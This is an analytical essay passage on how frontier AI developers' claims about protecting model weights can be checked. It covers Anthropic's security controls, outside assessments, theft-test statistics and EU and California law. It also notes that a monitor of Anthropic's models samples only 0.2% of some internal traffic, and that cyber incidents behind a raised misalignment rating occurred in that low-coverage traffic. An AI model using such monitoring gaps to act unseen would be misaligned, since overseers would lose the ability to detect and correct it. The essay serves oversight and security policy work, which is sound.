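The agent didn't try to take any weights. But an attacker who took control of such an agent could start with access meant for a trusted employee. A developer who claims to be secure against outside attackers should therefore specify whether the claim still holds if an attacker takes over one employee's account, and whether it holds if they take over one of that employee's agents.

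### A long list of controls

Anthropic's appendix lists ten controls, including a limit on outbound data, two-person approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, monitoring, and a rule that machines may run only approved programs. The list shows that the company has considered several stages of a theft, but it doesn't show how likely a theft is to succeed.

Suppose an attacker has ten possible routes. The developer stops 99% of attempts on nine of them and 50% on the tenth. Averaged across the routes, it stops about 94% of attempts, but an attacker who knows about the tenth route succeeds half the time. Adding another control to one of the nine strong routes would lengthen the developer's list of controls without changing that attacker's chance of success.

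A developer can truthfully say that it monitors internal use even if it checks only a small fraction of some traffic. According to the August report, one monitor of Anthropic's own models checks all of the model's written reasoning in common agent tools, while another checks only 0.2% of certain other internal traffic. All the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating happened in the traffic with 0.2% coverage, according to the blog post. If a monitor picks requests independently at that rate, it has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.998^100) of seeing at least one of 100 suspicious requests.

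Anthropic also redacted caveats on six of the ten weight-security controls without saying which six, so any given control more likely than not has a limitation that readers can't see. The redactions are defensible because a public list of weak points would help thieves. An outside assessor who has read the full version could publish which attacker tiers the hidden limitations matter for, without describing the limitations themselves.

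RAND's security levels are cumulative, so a company can have several SL4 measures and still be at or below SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic's rule on approved programs is an SL4 measure. Anthropic's limits on outbound data also resemble SL4, but Anthropic enforces them in the network, whereas RAND requires hardware enforcement.

### Who looked, and what they could see

The latest public assessment comes from a Financial Times story of December 4, 2026, in which two unnamed sources placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and considered that level well below what a developer needs against a state as capable as China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more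 and "should frankly be required to", according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. According to Faisal, Reuters could not independently verify the story, and neither company immediately responded to its requests for comment.

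Anthropic's objection has some merit. Without internal access, RAND could not inspect how the company had configured its servers or who had permission to copy the weights. It might have missed good defences Anthropic keeps secret, or weaknesses the company hasn't found. An outside assessment can therefore be too harsh or too generous. The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 is also too fine to trust without knowing which measures RAND found missing.

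The objection doesn't affect the main conclusion, however. Anthropic's own report puts the most capable state attackers out of scope, which is enough to show, without RAND's assessment, that Anthropic doesn't claim to stop them. The report also excludes sophisticated insiders, and SL3 covers insiders. This supports Rosen's view that Anthropic is not fully at SL3, at least in its stated target. OpenAI has made no equally clear public admission, so the rating of its security depends more on the unnamed sources and on Rosen.

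Outside reviewers can have limited access even when the company cooperates. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that they had relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They expect different terms for future reviews.

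That openness about terms is a good model, although the review doesn't cover weight security. An assessor reading someone else's review should look for the same details: which documents and systems the reviewers could examine, whether they could talk to staff privately, and who could stop them from publishing. Anthropic's current policy has separate sections on choosing outside reviewers and on their timing and access. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about it.

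### Trying to steal the weights

A developer can give an honest, detailed report of its own security without having tested it. Testing it means having someone with defined resources try to get the weights out and seeing whether they succeed.

In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao (*AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). A team of three is larger than RAND allows for OC2 and smaller than it allows for OC3, so the case is a warning about attackers well below the level of a state. It doesn't show that the team could have stolen OpenAI's weights, because they would still have had to reach and remove them.

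Bug-hunting programmes usually reward people for finding and reporting flaws, so participants have little reason to spend months moving quietly towards the weights. An assessor who wants to know about theft should ask for an exercise in which testers try to steal a harmless file as large as a compressed copy of the model. If the developer's staff know the date of the exercise, the developer will probably appear better at detecting theft than it is.

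One failed attempt is weak evidence of security. If a tier has a 60% chance of success, a single test will fail 40% of the time. To be 95% confident that the chance is no more than 20%, the upper limit of RAND's lowest score, a developer would need 14 independent attempts that all failed. With a 20% chance of success, 14 attempts would all fail about 4% of the time (0.8^14), while 13 would all fail about 5.5% of the time.

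At RAND's budget ceilings, 14 full OC3 operations would cost $14 million. Fourteen OC4 operations would cost $140 million, and each would take 100 people a year. A large developer could afford the OC3 tests, but the OC4 tests would be hard to staff at any price because few people with that experience work outside governments. Claims about OC4 and OC5 will therefore depend mostly on design analysis and tests of individual parts. Fourteen runs of one AI agent would cost less but wouldn't count as 14 independent tests.

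To make a checkable claim, a developer might state that ten outside professionals who start with one engineer's stolen login, $1 million and six months would have at most a 20% chance of taking a usable copy of any current model. The developer would also list what the claim excludes, such as distillation and staff with permission to copy weights, and give the date and result of the last test on those terms. This is less impressive than "secure against cybercriminals", but a second assessor could check it.

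### Legal duties and verification

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure, but it doesn't specify a tier. The code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, requires signatories to include insiders and outsiders without state backing among the attackers they name. Regulators will have to decide whether a company can meet that requirement while leaving out its most capable insiders.

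California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, but the developer chooses which attackers to protect against. Developers must also report weight theft that results in death or injury, but this clause would not require them to report a theft by a foreign state until someone was hurt. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

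These laws do more to make developers issue statements than to verify them. In a RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that successful regimes need a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Where one or more of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security had more gaps. SB 53 has an enforcement mechanism, but on security it mostly requires disclosure, and it doesn't provide for anyone to test a developer's defences by attempting a theft.

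Mitch and colleagues compared four approaches for AI developers.

| Approach | How someone would check | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Audits, inspections, government penetration tests | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Outside audits, vulnerability scans | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Outside audits, vulnerability scans | Medium-low | Low |
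| Self-regulation with government help | No common check | Low | Low |

Only the first approach includes government penetration tests, in which officials try to break in. It also protects whistleblowers and gives them a way to report problems, which matters because an employee may know about a forgotten copy of the weights that isn't in any document an auditor would see. Vulnerability scans are much cheaper, but they mainly find weaknesses that have already been described, so they are poor evidence of security against attackers who find new ones.

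A developer could get some of these benefits without waiting for a law. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the US government could offer companies voluntary access to its penetration testers and personnel vetting. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise as well. This would help with the upper tiers, where a company's own staff may not know what the attackers can do. But a company could decline the help or keep an embarrassing result to itself.

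Stricter rules would also have drawbacks. Rosen said that better protection would require companies to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict employees' access, and Mehta notes that these measures could slow the development of models. Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop the strongest attackers, so none could comply with a law that required such protection immediately. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching requirements to a company's risk and capacity. Regulators could start by requiring a theft test at OC3, which developers can already afford, and set a later deadline for protection against states.
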